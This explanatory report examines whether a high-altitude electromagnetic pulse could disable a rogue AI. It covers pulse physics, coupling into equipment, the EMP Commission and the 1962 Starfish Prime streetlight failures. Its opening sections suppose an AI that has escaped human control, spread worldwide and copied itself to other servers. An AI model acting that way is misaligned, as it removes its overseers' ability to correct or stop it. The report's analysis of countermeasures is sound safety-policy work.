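# High-altitude electromagnetic pulse against AI-controlled systems: the evidence and the cost to the people defending themselves

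## What the pulse is and why it has been suggested against AI

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) is the burst of electromagnetic energy that reaches the ground when a nuclear weapon explodes above the atmosphere. It passes through people without hurting them, but wires and cables pick it up and carry it into the equipment connected to them. It can interrupt or destroy electronics over a very wide region. HEMP was long discussed mainly in writing about nuclear war. More recently, a small amount of writing on artificial intelligence has considered it as a last resort against an AI system that has escaped human control. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines it alongside shutting down the Internet and releasing specialised programs to hunt down the hostile system.

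The argument for using the pulse is that an AI is software that needs working electronics, and a burst in space might disable the electronics of a whole region without anyone first having to find out which machines the AI occupied. The objection is that the people fighting the AI depend on the same electronics, and a pulse strong enough to stop a data centre would also reach a nearby pumping station. The US Congress created the EMP Commission to assess the threat from such a pulse. The commission's *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008) describes electronics as part of nearly every civilian system in the United States, and has chapters on electric power, telecommunications, banking, fuel, transport, food, water and emergency services.

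### The three parts of the pulse

Engineers divide a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) into three parts by order of arrival, because each part threatens different equipment. The pulse gets into equipment through coupling, in which a conductor acts as an antenna and the energy it collects travels along it as voltage and current.

E1 comes first and lasts about a millionth of a second. The Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* (2008) likens it to extremely intense static electricity that can overload the circuits of electronic devices within line of sight of the burst. It is the part of the pulse that directly threatens computers, network equipment and electronic controllers. Commercial surge arresters can handle lightning, but most reportedly react too slowly to stop E1.

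E2 comes after that first microsecond and before the slow final part. Its effects resemble those of lightning, so equipment with good lightning protection might withstand E2 alone without much trouble. However, the Congressional Research Service says E1 may have destroyed the protective devices before E2 arrives.

E3 lasts from seconds to minutes. The explosion disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and this slow disturbance drives currents through very long conductors, especially the transmission lines of the power grid. A large transformer at the end of a long line may be at great risk. A laptop on battery power is at almost no risk from E3 because small isolated systems pick up little of the pulse.

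Vermeer considers a strategy against AI that would aim to damage electronics with E1 alone, and he counts E3's harm to the grid mainly as collateral damage. In a footnote, he allows that future work might treat the loss of power as an intended effect, since it would also disable an AI. Cutting the power would extend the harm from mainly the servers' users to everyone who relies on the grid.

High-power microwave devices can produce pulses with similar effects without a nuclear explosion, but over a much smaller area. Vermeer set them aside because he thought they would be hard to scale up to global reach.

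### Field strength, upset and damage

The usual benchmark for the peak electric field of E1 is 50,000 volts per metre (50 kV/m). The voltage along a very short wire aligned with the field is roughly the field strength multiplied by the wire's length, so one centimetre of wire gives 50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts. Vermeer, who takes this example from a 2010 study of E1 and the American grid by Edward Savage, James Gilbert and William Radasky, writes that 500 volts could permanently ruin small components. Longer wires collect more of the energy, so a device on a very long cable is more vulnerable than the same device standing alone.

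E3 has a far weaker peak field than E1, but peak fields alone don't show which part of the pulse does more harm. The EMP Commission's *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017) recommended that governments and industry protect infrastructure against an E3 field of 85 volts per kilometre. That is 0.085 volts per metre, nearly 600,000 times weaker than the E1 benchmark. Along a 100-kilometre transmission line, however, a uniform field of that strength adds up to 8,500 volts, and it lasts far longer than a microsecond.

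The peak field is only one factor in what happens to a particular machine. The 50 kV/m figure is a benchmark for the worst exposure, and most places within reach of a burst would receive less. The effect also depends on the length and direction of the cables, the building or cabinet around the device, whether the device had power at the time, and details of its design. Two identical computers in neighbouring rooms could be affected quite differently because their network cables were run differently.

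The pulse can cause either upset or damage in a machine. An *upset* is a malfunction that ends by itself or after a reset, such as a server that freezes but works again after a restart. *Damage* is a failure that needs repair or replacement. The distinction is central to this subject because it determines how long recovery takes. A technician can restart a computer in minutes, but when the EMP Commission reported in 2008, some critical components of the power grid no longer had an American manufacturer and ordinarily took up to a year to obtain.

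An upset can still last longer than its definition suggests, because a reset may need someone on site who knows what to do. The commission had this worry about SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the computer systems operators use to monitor and run grids, pipelines and waterworks remotely. According to the Congressional Research Service, the commission found that this automation had allowed companies and agencies to cut the staff who knew how to operate the equipment by hand. A frozen controller at an unattended site stays frozen until someone with that knowledge gets there, and the company may no longer employ anyone who has it.

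### What an AI-controlled system is made of

Vermeer uses "loss of control" to mean that an AI system is operating outside human control and in ways its developers or users did not intend, and he calls such a system a rogue AI. He considers only the most extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread across the world, or is about to, and threatens human welfare and the continuity of the US government on a catastrophic scale. He also supposes that it might be able to survive and function without people to maintain it.

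Even such a system would consist of physical things. The model runs on processors in data centres. Keating (2026), in the Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI*, points out that current models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, and that a rogue system could copy itself to any other servers within its reach. Networks connect these sites through routers, switches, exchanges where network operators hand traffic to one another, and undersea cables, of which more than 600 were active or planned in early 2025. All of it needs electricity, from the grid or from generators and batteries on site. If the AI acts in the physical world, it does so through robots, drones and industrial controllers.

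Much of the equipment a hostile AI would use is ordinary civilian equipment. If an AI took over the controllers of a waterworks, it would be running on the waterworks' own electronics, and a pulse that destroyed those electronics would also destroy the means of supplying water. Some equipment matters to only one side. The AI's opponents could accept losing a data centre that runs only the hostile system, but damage to a hospital the system has never accessed would harm only them. Most of the argument over HEMP concerns the large amount of equipment that both sides would need.

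### Where the suggestion came from

The idea was circulating before RAND studied it. Vermeer's RAND paper, published in November 2025, introduces HEMP as a possible last resort by citing a CNBC article by Kevin Williams, dated 24 July 2025, on whether a "kill switch" could save humanity from an AI takeover. Vermeer later told Vox that in discussions of catastrophic AI, people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and his paper seems to be an attempt to make somebody work through the details.

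Vermeer chose his three options because each could conceivably reach the whole world and the United States might be able to carry it out alone and quickly. That is why the list includes a nuclear weapon but leaves out the far milder measure of cutting the power to a data centre, which is local. He stressed that local measures would still probably be a critical part of any real response. He ended up doubtful that HEMP would be a viable option.

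The paper is a preliminary analysis and contains no new experiments. Its account of the pulse rests largely on a study of the power grid that Savage, Gilbert and Radasky wrote fifteen years earlier, without AI in mind. Most of the evidence on the subject also had a different purpose. Engineers and officials gathered it to find out how badly an enemy's HEMP would hurt a modern country. Findings that are reassuring for that purpose become discouraging when the question is whether a country should use HEMP on itself, or on the world, to stop an AI. If commercial computers turn out to be hard to damage, for example, a pulse is less likely to work.

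### The question to put to the evidence

The case for using HEMP against an AI depends on whether the pulse would reduce the AI's capacity to act more than it reduces the defenders' capacity, and for how long. Vermeer makes this one of the conditions for HEMP to be viable. The attack would have to do more harm to the AI's ability to threaten humanity than to people's ability to respond to whatever the AI did next. Evidence that HEMP can destroy computers is therefore not enough to justify using it. Nor would terrible harm to society be enough to rule it out, at least for someone who believes that the alternative is extinction.

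How long each side's losses last matters as much as which side loses more. Suppose, for illustration, that a pulse halted nine-tenths of the AI's computing for a week and half of a country's water supply for three months. On the first day the defenders would appear to be winning. By the third week the AI would have its computers back, while the defenders would be boiling river water. An interruption is also more dangerous for people than for software, which can sit on a disk without power and later resume from where it stopped. People cannot survive without water for more than a few days.

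### The EMP Commission

Much of the public evidence comes from one body, the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States from Electromagnetic Pulse Attack, or EMP Commission. Congress established it through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, after several experts warned that American infrastructure and forces were vulnerable. The mandate that Congress renewed for 2006 was to investigate how vulnerable electricity-dependent systems were in the military, the rest of the government and the private sector, and to recommend what to do about it.

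The commission sat from 2001 to 2005, from 2007 to 2008 and from 2016 to 2017. In July 2004 it presented a five-volume report to the House Armed Services Committee. The public could read the executive summary and the assessment of infrastructure, but the other three volumes, on the threat and on military matters, were classified. *Critical National Infrastructures* followed in April 2008 and drew on tests and simulations the commission sponsored. The last executive report is dated July 2017, though the Department of Defense did not clear it for publication until April 2018. According to the commission, delays at the department pushed the first meeting of the final round back to January 2017, and the mandate expired that June before the members could complete everything Congress had asked of them.

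The commission's reports need careful reading because it was both the best-informed public source on HEMP and an advocate for protection against it. By 2017 it was calling the pulse an existential threat to the United States and urging the president to put one official in charge of defending against it. The Congressional Research Service reported that some analysts thought the critical infrastructure would survive, because limited tests had shown modern commercial equipment to be surprisingly resistant. It also reported the counterargument that some of the military's past tests might have been flawed or incomplete, and that electronics become easier to disrupt as circuits shrink.

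### Why the evidence is indirect

This disagreement has lasted partly because nobody can run the decisive experiment. The United States and the Soviet Union both exploded nuclear weapons at high altitude in 1962, and one of the American tests, Starfish Prime, disturbed electrical equipment in Hawaii. In 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space. The electronics of 1962 had little in common with a modern server, so researchers have had to combine old test records with simulators that expose single devices to an artificial pulse, computer models of the grid, and comparisons with solar storms. Vermeer writes that the effects of a HEMP attack are probably unknowable without setting one off.

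Even indirect research was scarce for long periods. In 2004 the commission found that the military had mothballed or dismantled its test facilities. In 2008 it found that modern electronic systems in civilian infrastructure had undergone only limited testing.

The other reason is secrecy. The EMP Commission complained in 2017 that the Department of Defense held by far the most knowledge about HEMP and had largely failed to share it with other agencies or the companies that run the infrastructure. Electric utilities and equipment makers said that without an unclassified specification of E3 they could not design countermeasures or justify the expense. The commission tried to fill that gap with its figure of 85 volts per kilometre, which its staff had to derive from measurements of two Soviet tests in 1962.

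People with access to the secret material also disagree. In 2014 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, a body within the American intelligence community, issued a classified assessment of electromagnetic pulse. The commission called it "factually erroneous and analytically unsound" and asked the Director of National Intelligence to have it replaced.

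## Theory: how the pulse forms, how far it reaches and how it enters equipment

Much of the research on HEMP is secret, but the basic physics of E1 has been public since the 1960s. Conrad Longmire at Los Alamos, and William Karzas and Richard Latter at RAND, worked it out independently in the middle of that decade. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) explains it at length as part of a study of the American power grid. Engineers can use this theory to estimate where the pulse would be strong and which equipment would collect most of its energy, but not to tell which machines would then fail.

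### How E1 forms

A nuclear explosion gives off a very short flash of gamma rays, a high-energy form of light. The flash carries only about 0.1 per cent of the explosion's energy. Nothing in space stops the gamma rays, so they spread out at the speed of light in a shell a few metres thick. The part of the shell heading towards the Earth meets little air until it is about 40 kilometres above the ground. Between about 40 and 20 kilometres, the gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules. Physicists call this process Compton scattering and the freed electrons Compton electrons.

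On average, the electrons set off in the same direction as the gamma rays, away from the burst. This forward motion creates an electric field that stays in the upper air. The Earth's magnetic field also pushes the moving electrons sideways, so their paths curve. Because an enormous number of electrons curve the same way at almost the same moment, they form a sudden sideways current high in the atmosphere. This current radiates the pulse as an electromagnetic wave, just as the current in a broadcasting antenna radiates a radio signal.

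The wave grows so strong because it travels downward with the gamma rays at the same speed. Electrons freed at 35 kilometres radiate a little of it. When that part of the wave reaches 30 kilometres, the gamma rays are just freeing new electrons there, whose radiation adds to it. The wave builds up over tens of kilometres until the air has absorbed nearly all the gamma rays. It then continues to the ground as an ordinary radio wave and weakens only by spreading out.

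The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, publishes a typical E1 pulse. It climbs to 50 kV/m in about 5 billionths of a second and stays above half that strength for 23 billionths of a second. Such a short pulse carries little energy, about 0.115 joules for each square metre it crosses. Savage and colleagues estimate that an FM radio station with a 10-kilowatt transmitter delivers as much to a receiver a mile away in roughly three minutes, although its peak field there is more than 70,000 times weaker. They also calculate that the whole E1 pulse from a 500-kiloton explosion carries about 1,460 kilowatt-hours, or 53 days of electricity for an American household, spread over nearly 3 million square kilometres. E1 is dangerous because its energy arrives almost all at once in circuits built to run on a few volts.

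### The limit on the peak field

A bigger bomb doesn't make a proportionately stronger pulse, because the gamma rays also make the air conduct electricity. A typical Compton electron hits other air molecules and eventually frees about 30,000 slower electrons. The electric field of the growing wave pushes these slower electrons, producing a current that opposes the one creating the wave.

A simplified equation from Savage and colleagues describes the contest between the two currents:

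2 × dE/dz + Z₀σE = −Z₀J

E is the electric field of the wave and z is the distance it has travelled downward. J is the sideways current of the Compton electrons (per unit area), σ is the conductivity of the air, and Z₀ is a constant of about 377 ohms. At the very start the air hardly conducts, so the term with σ is negligible and the field grows in proportion to the current and the distance. Later, as the conductivity rises, the field stops growing and settles near

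E ≈ −J/σ

where the minus sign only gives the direction. Twice as many gamma rays would produce about twice the Compton current J, but they would also produce about twice the conductivity σ, and the ratio would hardly change. Engineers call this effect saturation.

Nuclear weapons range in yield from a few kilotons to tens of megatons, a factor of several thousand, but Savage and colleagues estimate that the maximum E1 field varies by only about a factor of ten across all known devices. A low-yield weapon can in some cases produce a higher peak field than a much larger one. Hartnett (2024) also found, in *The Karzas-Latter-Seiler Model of a High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse*, that raising the yield beyond a few hundred kilotons had very little effect on the peak. He used a computer model that he wrote at RAND and released to the public.

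Yield makes some difference to how widely a strong field extends, because saturation weakens far from the burst, where the gamma rays are less intense. But because of saturation, if a field near the usual 50 kV/m benchmark did not disable a certain kind of computer, a bigger bomb would probably not do much better against an AI running on it.

### How E3 arises

E3, by contrast, begins when hot, electrically charged debris and gas from the explosion expand and distort the Earth's magnetic field. Engineers call this stage the blast wave. In the second stage, the heave, the debris rises through the magnetic field and distorts it further. Together, the two stages change the magnetic field at the surface over seconds to minutes, which creates an electric field in the ground and along any line above it.

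The result is a slow, almost steady current in long transmission lines. Lee and Overbye (2018), in *Comparing the Impact of HEMP Electric Field Waveforms on a Synthetic Grid*, add up the electric field along each line's route to get a voltage, then calculate the current that voltage drives through the network. The current also flows through the transformers at the ends of the lines. These are built for alternating current, and adding a steady current can magnetise their iron cores to the limit, which makes the transformers heat up and draw extra power from the grid.

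The strength of E3 depends heavily on how well the rock below conducts, down to hundreds of kilometres. The same magnetic disturbance produces a stronger electric field in ground that conducts poorly. In the simplest model, where conductivity is the same at every depth, the field is inversely proportional to the square root of the conductivity, so ground with a tenth of the conductivity has a field about 3.2 times stronger.

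This makes published figures for E3 easy to misread. A 1985 report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory gave a peak of 24 volts per kilometre, and the International Electrotechnical Commission gave 40 in 1996. The commission's figure is higher because the commission assumed ground one-tenth as conductive. When Lee and Overbye recalculated it for Oak Ridge's ground, it fell to 12.2 volts per kilometre.

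They did the same with the EMP Commission's recommended peak of about 85 volts per kilometre, using models of the ground in different parts of the United States. For one version of that pulse, the calculated field was about 10 volts per kilometre in the least affected region and 108 in the most affected. Geology alone could therefore expose two power companies under the same explosion to E3 fields that differed by a factor of ten.

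### How far the pulse reaches

E1 travels in straight lines, so it reaches every place from which an observer could see the burst if nothing stood in the way. On a smooth globe the edge of the exposed region is the horizon as seen from the burst, and the area inside it is

A = 2πR² × (1 − R/(R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and h is the height of the burst. For a burst at 100 kilometres the formula gives about 3.9 million square kilometres, within a circle whose radius along the ground is about 1,120 kilometres. At 400 kilometres the area is about 15 million square kilometres and the radius about 2,200 kilometres.

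The continental United States covers about 8 million square kilometres. The lower burst would therefore expose an area half its size, and the higher one an area nearly twice its size, though a circle fits no country's borders neatly. Even the higher burst would reach only about 3 per cent of the Earth's surface. As h increases without limit, the area approaches 2πR², which is half the globe, so a single burst could never reach an AI with copies on every continent. (The number of bursts needed to cover even one country is a question for the case against using HEMP.)

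The pulse reaches the whole exposed area almost simultaneously. From 100 kilometres up, the wave takes a third of a millisecond to reach the ground directly below and 3.8 milliseconds to reach the horizon. By comparison, one cycle of alternating current in an American power line takes 16.7 milliseconds. A system at the centre of the region could not warn one at the edge in time for it to react.

A place exposed to E1 may receive far less than 50 kV/m, however. Savage and colleagues mapped the peak field for a burst 75 kilometres above the central United States. The average over the exposed area was 10.4 per cent of the value at the strongest point. If the strongest point received 50 kV/m, the average would be about 5 kV/m.

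Much of this unevenness comes from the Earth's magnetic field. Electrons curve most when they cross the field at right angles and don't curve when they move along it. In the northern hemisphere, this makes the pulse weak slightly north of the point below the burst and strong in a crescent to the south. Engineers call maps of this pattern "smile diagrams". Hartnett's model produced the same shape, which was upside down for a burst over Sydney, as the theory predicts.

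Distance also weakens the pulse. Towards the horizon, the gamma rays have spread out further and enter the atmosphere at a shallow angle, which produces a weaker, slower pulse. Raising the burst therefore exposes more ground but weakens the field. Gamma rays from a burst at 100 kilometres travel about 60 kilometres straight down before they reach the layer where E1 forms. From 400 kilometres they travel about 360, six times as far, and arrive spread 36 times more thinly. Because of saturation, the field falls by much less than a factor of 36. A map that shows only the area exposed will still exaggerate what a high burst could do to computers and to everyone else's equipment.

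The horizon rule applies to E1 but not to E3, whose reach depends on how the magnetic disturbance spreads. The 1985 Oak Ridge report put the area affected by E3 at 1,600 by 1,600 kilometres.

### How the pulse gets into equipment

The field harms equipment mostly through the currents it creates in wiring, and seldom by acting on a component directly. In this process, called coupling, the electric part of the wave pushes charge along a wire and the magnetic part drives current around any loop the wiring forms.

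Multiplying field strength by wire length gives about 500 volts for 1 centimetre of wire at 50 kV/m, and about 5,000 volts for 10 centimetres. At the average field in Savage and colleagues' example, the two wires would collect about 50 and 500 volts. Even these lower voltages are far above the few volts on which modern circuits operate, but they wouldn't necessarily make the circuits fail.

The direction of the wire also matters, because only the part of the field that points along the wire pushes charge down its length. If θ is the angle between the two, then

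V = E × L × cos θ

A 10-centimetre wire parallel to a 50 kV/m field collects 5,000 volts. At 60 degrees to the field it collects 2,500 volts, and at 90 degrees, in theory, it collects nothing. In the example over the central United States, the horizontal field ran roughly in circles around the centre of the exposed region. Due south of the centre it ran east–west, so a short east–west wire there would collect much more than a north–south one.

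The ground reflects the wave, and close to the surface the reflection partly cancels the horizontal field while strengthening the vertical one. A cable that runs up a wall may therefore pick up more than its length suggests.

Multiplying field strength by wire length no longer gives the voltage from E1 once a wire is more than a few metres long. A pulse lasting 23 billionths of a second is only about 7 metres long, so it passes along a long wire without ever covering all of it at once. Savage and colleagues calculated currents of up to hundreds of amperes for wires in the open, including one 100 metres long and 5 metres above the ground. Beyond a kilometre or so, extra length adds little to the effect of E1. E3 lasts long enough to act on an entire transmission line at once, so the voltage it produces keeps rising with line length over hundreds of kilometres.

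A metal case keeps much of the field away from the circuits inside it, but each metal cable that enters the case for power or data can carry the pulse in. Some of the field also leaks through ventilation holes and the seams between panels.

Inside the equipment, the pulse arrives on many wires at once as a false signal at a much higher voltage than the real ones. It lasts a long time by a computer's standards. A 3-gigahertz processor completes about 70 clock cycles in 23 billionths of a second, ample time for wrong values to get into a calculation or a command. Physical damage may need little energy from the pulse itself. If the surge opens a path for current across the machine's power supply, the supply can burn out the components along that path.

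On this account, a machine's exposure depends more on the wiring attached to it than on how much computing it does. Electrical substations have long control cables between the equipment in the yard and the control building, often in shallow trenches under gravel that gives little protection. A server with short cables, in a metal rack deep inside a building, could well pick up less energy from the pulse. Data centres also have long power and control cables, so the comparison isn't settled. Still, nothing in the physics of coupling suggests that E1 would affect the computers running an AI but not the grid.

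### Some common errors

Savage and colleagues ended their study with an appendix on myths about E1, because so much of the reliable literature was classified or hard to obtain. One myth is that only a very large weapon matters, but because of saturation, smaller weapons can also produce a strong pulse. Another is that the pulse brings radiation down to the people below, but the gamma rays and fast electrons stay at the altitudes where the pulse forms, and only the electromagnetic wave reaches the ground.

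A wristwatch is much too small to collect a harmful amount of energy from the pulse, although films and Internet discussions often have every watch failing and every car stopping. Cars have fairly short wiring and some protection from their metal bodies, so the three engineers expected the pulse to affect probably just a small fraction of them. They added that this advantage might shrink as manufacturers replaced metal with lighter materials.

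Switching equipment off, as is often advised, reduces the risk because the machine's own power supply can no longer add to the damage, but a surge from a long cable can still destroy the machine. Short cables are generally safer than long ones, but no particular length is safe, partly because a cable of a certain length can act as an antenna and resonate with the pulse.

The appendix is equally critical of people who expect the end of civilisation and people who expect little to happen. Some of the second group cite the mild effects of the 1962 Starfish Prime test in Hawaii, but these are a poor guide to the worst case today because the electronics were older, Hawaii was near the edge of the exposed region, where the field was far below the worst case, and the islands had no power lines as long as a continent's.

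### Which parts of the theory have support from measurements

The theory of E1 came after the nuclear tests that best support it. In 1957 the physicist Hans Bethe estimated the signal from a high-altitude burst without accounting for the electrons' curved paths, and his estimate was far too low. During the United States' 1962 tests, the pulse drove some of the recording instruments off scale. Longmire showed in lectures in 1963 and 1964 that the electrons' curved paths explained the high peak.

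According to *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (2016), three of the American bursts, at heights of 400, 97 and 50 kilometres, produced early fields of tens of kilovolts per metre, so real explosions support the general scale of the benchmark. In a more detailed check in 1977, Longmire and Daniel Higgins compared a calculated pulse with a recording from one high-altitude test, after allowing for distortions from the instruments and the metal aircraft carrying them. The two curves agreed very well. The comparison covers only the frequencies the instruments could record, and the theorists already knew the pulse was strong, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made before the test would have been.

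Nobody has reproduced the whole process in a laboratory, because the gamma rays would need many kilometres of air. Researchers have tested parts of it separately, and the part that sets the peak matched theory less well. At Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory, researchers fired extremely short X-ray pulses into air and measured how quickly it began to conduct. The usual model predicted a much faster rise in conductivity than they measured. A model in which newly freed electrons initially move less readily fitted better, but Savage and colleagues considered this an improvised correction. If conductivity does build up more slowly than the standard calculations assume, the real peak could be higher than they predict.

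*Radiative Reactions and Coherence Modeling in the High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* examines the opposite possibility, that the true peak is lower than 50 kV/m because standard calculations leave out a force that slows the Compton electrons. The 50 kV/m benchmark dates back at least to a pulse that Bell Laboratories engineers published in 1975. Their pulse took about 10 billionths of a second to rise and more than 100 billionths to fall to half its peak. Later standards kept the peak but made the pulse much shorter. The figure is best read as a convention for designing and testing equipment.

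Outsiders have few ways to settle such questions. Hartnett knew of no other publicly available E1 program, and he warned that his own was probably right only to within a factor of ten. For example, it gives every Compton electron the same energy and direction, and a constant speed until the electron suddenly stops.

The figure of 85 volts per kilometre for E3 combines measurements with assumptions. Scientists recorded the magnetic disturbance from each of two Soviet bursts, at heights of 150 and 300 kilometres, at three places on the ground. The EMP Commission's staff converted those records into electric fields by assuming uniform ground. They then scaled the results up, because the instruments were not where the disturbance was greatest and because the field is stronger at lower latitudes such as those of the United States.

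The last step, from a surge on a cable to its effect on the machine, has not been calculated reliably. Savage and colleagues report that attempts to predict the level at which a system would fail, or which part would fail first, were typically very inaccurate, so engineers generally had to test the equipment with a simulator.

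## What the 1962 nuclear tests showed

In 1962, American and Soviet nuclear explosions sent strong electromagnetic pulses over areas with working telephones and electric lights. Almost all observations of HEMP's effects on civilian equipment come from those tests. The record is patchy because both governments were mainly interested in missiles, radar and military communications, and investigators reconstructed much of the civilian damage years later.

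### Starfish Prime

The American test Starfish Prime took place at 11 p.m. Honolulu time on 8 July 1962 (9 July in universal time). A missile from Johnston Island in the Pacific carried a warhead of about 1.4 megatons to a height of 400 kilometres, where it exploded about 1,450 kilometres from Honolulu.

*A "Quick Look" at the Technical Results of Starfish Prime* (Narin and Dumas, 1962) compiles the results available within about ten days of the test. The scientists wanted to know, among other things, whether a high-altitude nuclear burst could destroy missiles, blind radar and disrupt long-distance radio. The burst affected radar and radio appreciably less than they had expected. An officer on Kwajalein, 1,400 miles to the west, saw a white flash through the clouds, and then the whole eastern sky turned dull red. The display lasted at least seven minutes.

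Stations under the sea, on land and in aircraft picked up strong electromagnetic signals many hundreds of kilometres from the burst. Some recordings ran off scale and were useless because, as Savage and colleagues explain, engineers had set up those instruments using early estimates of the pulse that were far too low.

In 1962, small rockets measured the magnetic disturbance that produces E3. Palmer Dyal, the scientist in charge, kept the tapes in his garage for about forty years and published the data in 2006. *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test* (Boatman, 2022) describes how physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used the data to check a computer model of E3. The model reproduced the rocket measurements from basic physics, which is good evidence for the theory of the disturbance in space, but the comparison did not test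 what E3 would do to a power grid.

### The reports from Hawaii

Emanuelson's *Operation Fishbowl* (2009) lists the damage usually reported in Hawaii: about 300 streetlights went out, numerous burglar alarms rang and a telephone company's microwave link was damaged. Savage and colleagues add that air-raid sirens went off and that a radio transmitter that was part of an experiment was damaged. Boatman writes that Kauai lost communications with the other islands, which may refer to the same microwave failure.

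These reports are thin, except for those about the streetlights. The others date from decades after the test and don't record how many alarms rang or stayed silent, or which part of the microwave link failed. An alarm with long wires could plausibly react to a pulse, but without those counts nobody can work out how vulnerable alarms were in general. Crawford also warns in *street lighting and nuclear war* that people tend to connect unrelated events with something as dramatic as a nuclear explosion.

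The streetlight failures are much better documented. The next day's *Honolulu Advertiser* reported that lights on two streets had gone out at the instant of the explosion, according to several people who called the police. Later that month the *Honolulu Star-Bulletin* reported that a city official blamed the bomb for blown fuses in nine areas. Around 1963, Livermore sent Jim Watson to interview the city's repairmen and look through their records.

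In *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (1989), Charles Vittitoe of Sandia National Laboratories combined this material with later interviews and samples of the old fuses. He then calculated whether the pulse could have produced enough voltage to cause the failures.

### Three hundred lamps or thirty circuits

Some accounts say that about 300 lamps went out, a figure from a 1967 *Star-Bulletin* article. Others say that about 30 circuits failed, a figure from Watson's enquiries.

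The figure of 300 lamps is probably too low. It would mean that the 30 affected circuits had an average of only ten lamps each, when they typically had about 20, which would make about 600 lamps in total. The circuit that Vittitoe studied, on Ferdinand Street, had 30. Watson found records of 23 repairs, which would mean about 460 lamps at 20 per circuit, but those records didn't cover every district, and the foreman, Willy Souza, recalled many more failures than the repairmen had written down. Even by the higher estimates, nearly all the streetlights kept working, since the 30 circuits held only about 1 per cent of them.

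### How the lights failed

These streetlights were wired in series, so the same current of 6.6 amperes flowed through every lamp and, without protection, one burnt-out bulb would break the whole circuit. Engineers solved this with a *cutout*, which works in the opposite way to an ordinary fuse. It normally blocks current, but when a bulb fails, the voltage across the cutout rises until a spark jumps its gap. The current can then flow past the dead bulb.

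On some residential streets the poles had no room for high-voltage lighting lines, so a transformer supplied a separate loop of lamps at a lower voltage. Each loop had a larger cutout, made of two lead disks with thin plastic washers between them. If a wire broke, this cutout would let the current bypass the entire loop. On the night of the test the wires were intact, but some of these cutouts sparked and the lamps beyond them went dark. The repairmen found no damaged bulbs. They filed the lead disks clean and put them back, which took about five minutes.

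Vittitoe took the strength of the pulse from a calculation by Conrad Longmire, one of the physicists who had explained E1. The calculation gave a peak of 5.6 kV/m at Honolulu, about a ninth of the usual 50 kV/m benchmark, and was probably accurate to within a factor of two.

Ferdinand Street happened to point almost along the pulse's direction of travel. The pulse therefore swept along the wires at nearly the same speed as the voltage it was creating, and the voltage kept building up. For a perfectly straight pair of wires, Vittitoe's formula comes to roughly

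V ≈ 67 × E × d

where E is the horizontal part of the field (3,470 volts per metre), d is the distance between the wires (0.368 metres) and 67 is the effect of the angle. The result, after a small correction for the vertical part of the field, is 84,000 volts. The cutouts were supposed to spark at 1,000 to 1,200 volts, so on this figure far more of them should have failed.

The real wiring was less favourable to the pulse. Vittitoe reduced the estimate in steps:

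| What he took into account | Voltage |
|---|---|
| Ideal straight wires and the full peak field | 84,000 |
| The ground's reflection, which cancels most of the pulse | 20,000 |
| A more realistic electrical load at the end of the wires | 10,000 |
| The junction where the pulse splits between several lines | 1,700 |
| A further reflection where the wires meet the transformer's cable | 950 |

Reflection from the ground strongly affected the voltage on the wires. The reflected wave arrived 9.5 billionths of a second after the direct wave, while the pulse took several times that long to peak. A faster-rising pulse would have put more voltage on the wires before the reflection arrived.

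The final estimate of 950 volts is just under the cutouts' rating. The lighting circuit's own voltage, up to about 750 volts, could add to the pulse or work against it, depending on when the pulse arrived and which way the wiring ran. Years of filing had also left some cutouts in worse condition than others. A voltage so close to the rating would be expected to set off only some of the cutouts, which is what happened.

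The pulse supplied very little of the energy that did the damage. Vittitoe estimated that it could have delivered about 56 millionths of a joule to a cutout, enough to melt roughly a millionth of a gram of lead. Once the spark had opened a path, the lighting system's own current melted more of the lead and made the short circuit permanent.

### How far to trust the calculation

Vittitoe concluded that the pulse caused the damage, but he didn't claim his analysis was rigorous. He had to reduce the first estimate nearly ninetyfold, using rough assumptions about wiring the city had since replaced. A moderate change in one or two of those assumptions would put the voltage well above or well below the cutouts' limit.

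In a 1988 conference paper, *Did high-altitude EMP cause the Hawaiian streetlight incident?*, he placed the voltages from the electromagnetic pulse (EMP) "beyond the threshold" for damage, but in his 1989 report he placed them at the threshold. His early analysis had assumed that the transformer was right beside the cutout, when it was about 4 metres higher up the pole. The calculation is good evidence that the pulse could have put out the lights, but the timing and number of failures are stronger evidence that it did.

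Vittitoe calculated that the pulse could have driven about 140 amperes through the streetlights. Each lamp had a small cutout, which he expected to start failing above 13.2 amperes, yet none of them failed. Two colleagues then tested twelve similar cutouts with extremely short pulses at five times their maximum rated voltage, and all survived. Vittitoe concluded that the pulse was over too quickly for the small cutouts to respond.

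Vittitoe compared a surge of 140 amperes with a failure level of about 14 for the small cutouts that survived. A surge can far exceed a device's normal failure level without harming it if the surge is short enough. Savage and colleagues later cited the same figures for the circuits that failed, which makes the damage look almost inevitable.

### The sceptics' case

There is evidence against some sceptics' suggestion that the flash turned off the streetlights by triggering their photocells. Don Shuster of Sandia proposed that the sudden glare had switched many circuits off and on at once and overstressed them. But the photocells had built-in delays of several seconds to several minutes so that headlights and lightning wouldn't trigger them. Alan Lloyd, an engineer who watched the explosion from a hillside near Pearl Harbor, saw no streetlights go out in his field of view. If the photocells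 had switched off whole districts, the mercury-vapour lamps would have taken five to ten minutes to come back on, and neither Lloyd nor the newspapers mentioned such a delay.

Coincidence is even less likely. A severe storm typically caused about four such failures, but about 30 circuits failed that night, and the repairmen did not blame a storm. Several witnesses also said the failures happened at the moment of the flash.

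The sceptics have a stronger case on scale. Mario Rabinowitz of the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, pointed out that 30 circuits were a small fraction of the system and no sign of mass destruction. Crawford adds that the cutouts were deliberately weak links and worked as intended when the voltage rose. The power company equipment that supplied the lights had far stronger insulation and suffered no damage.

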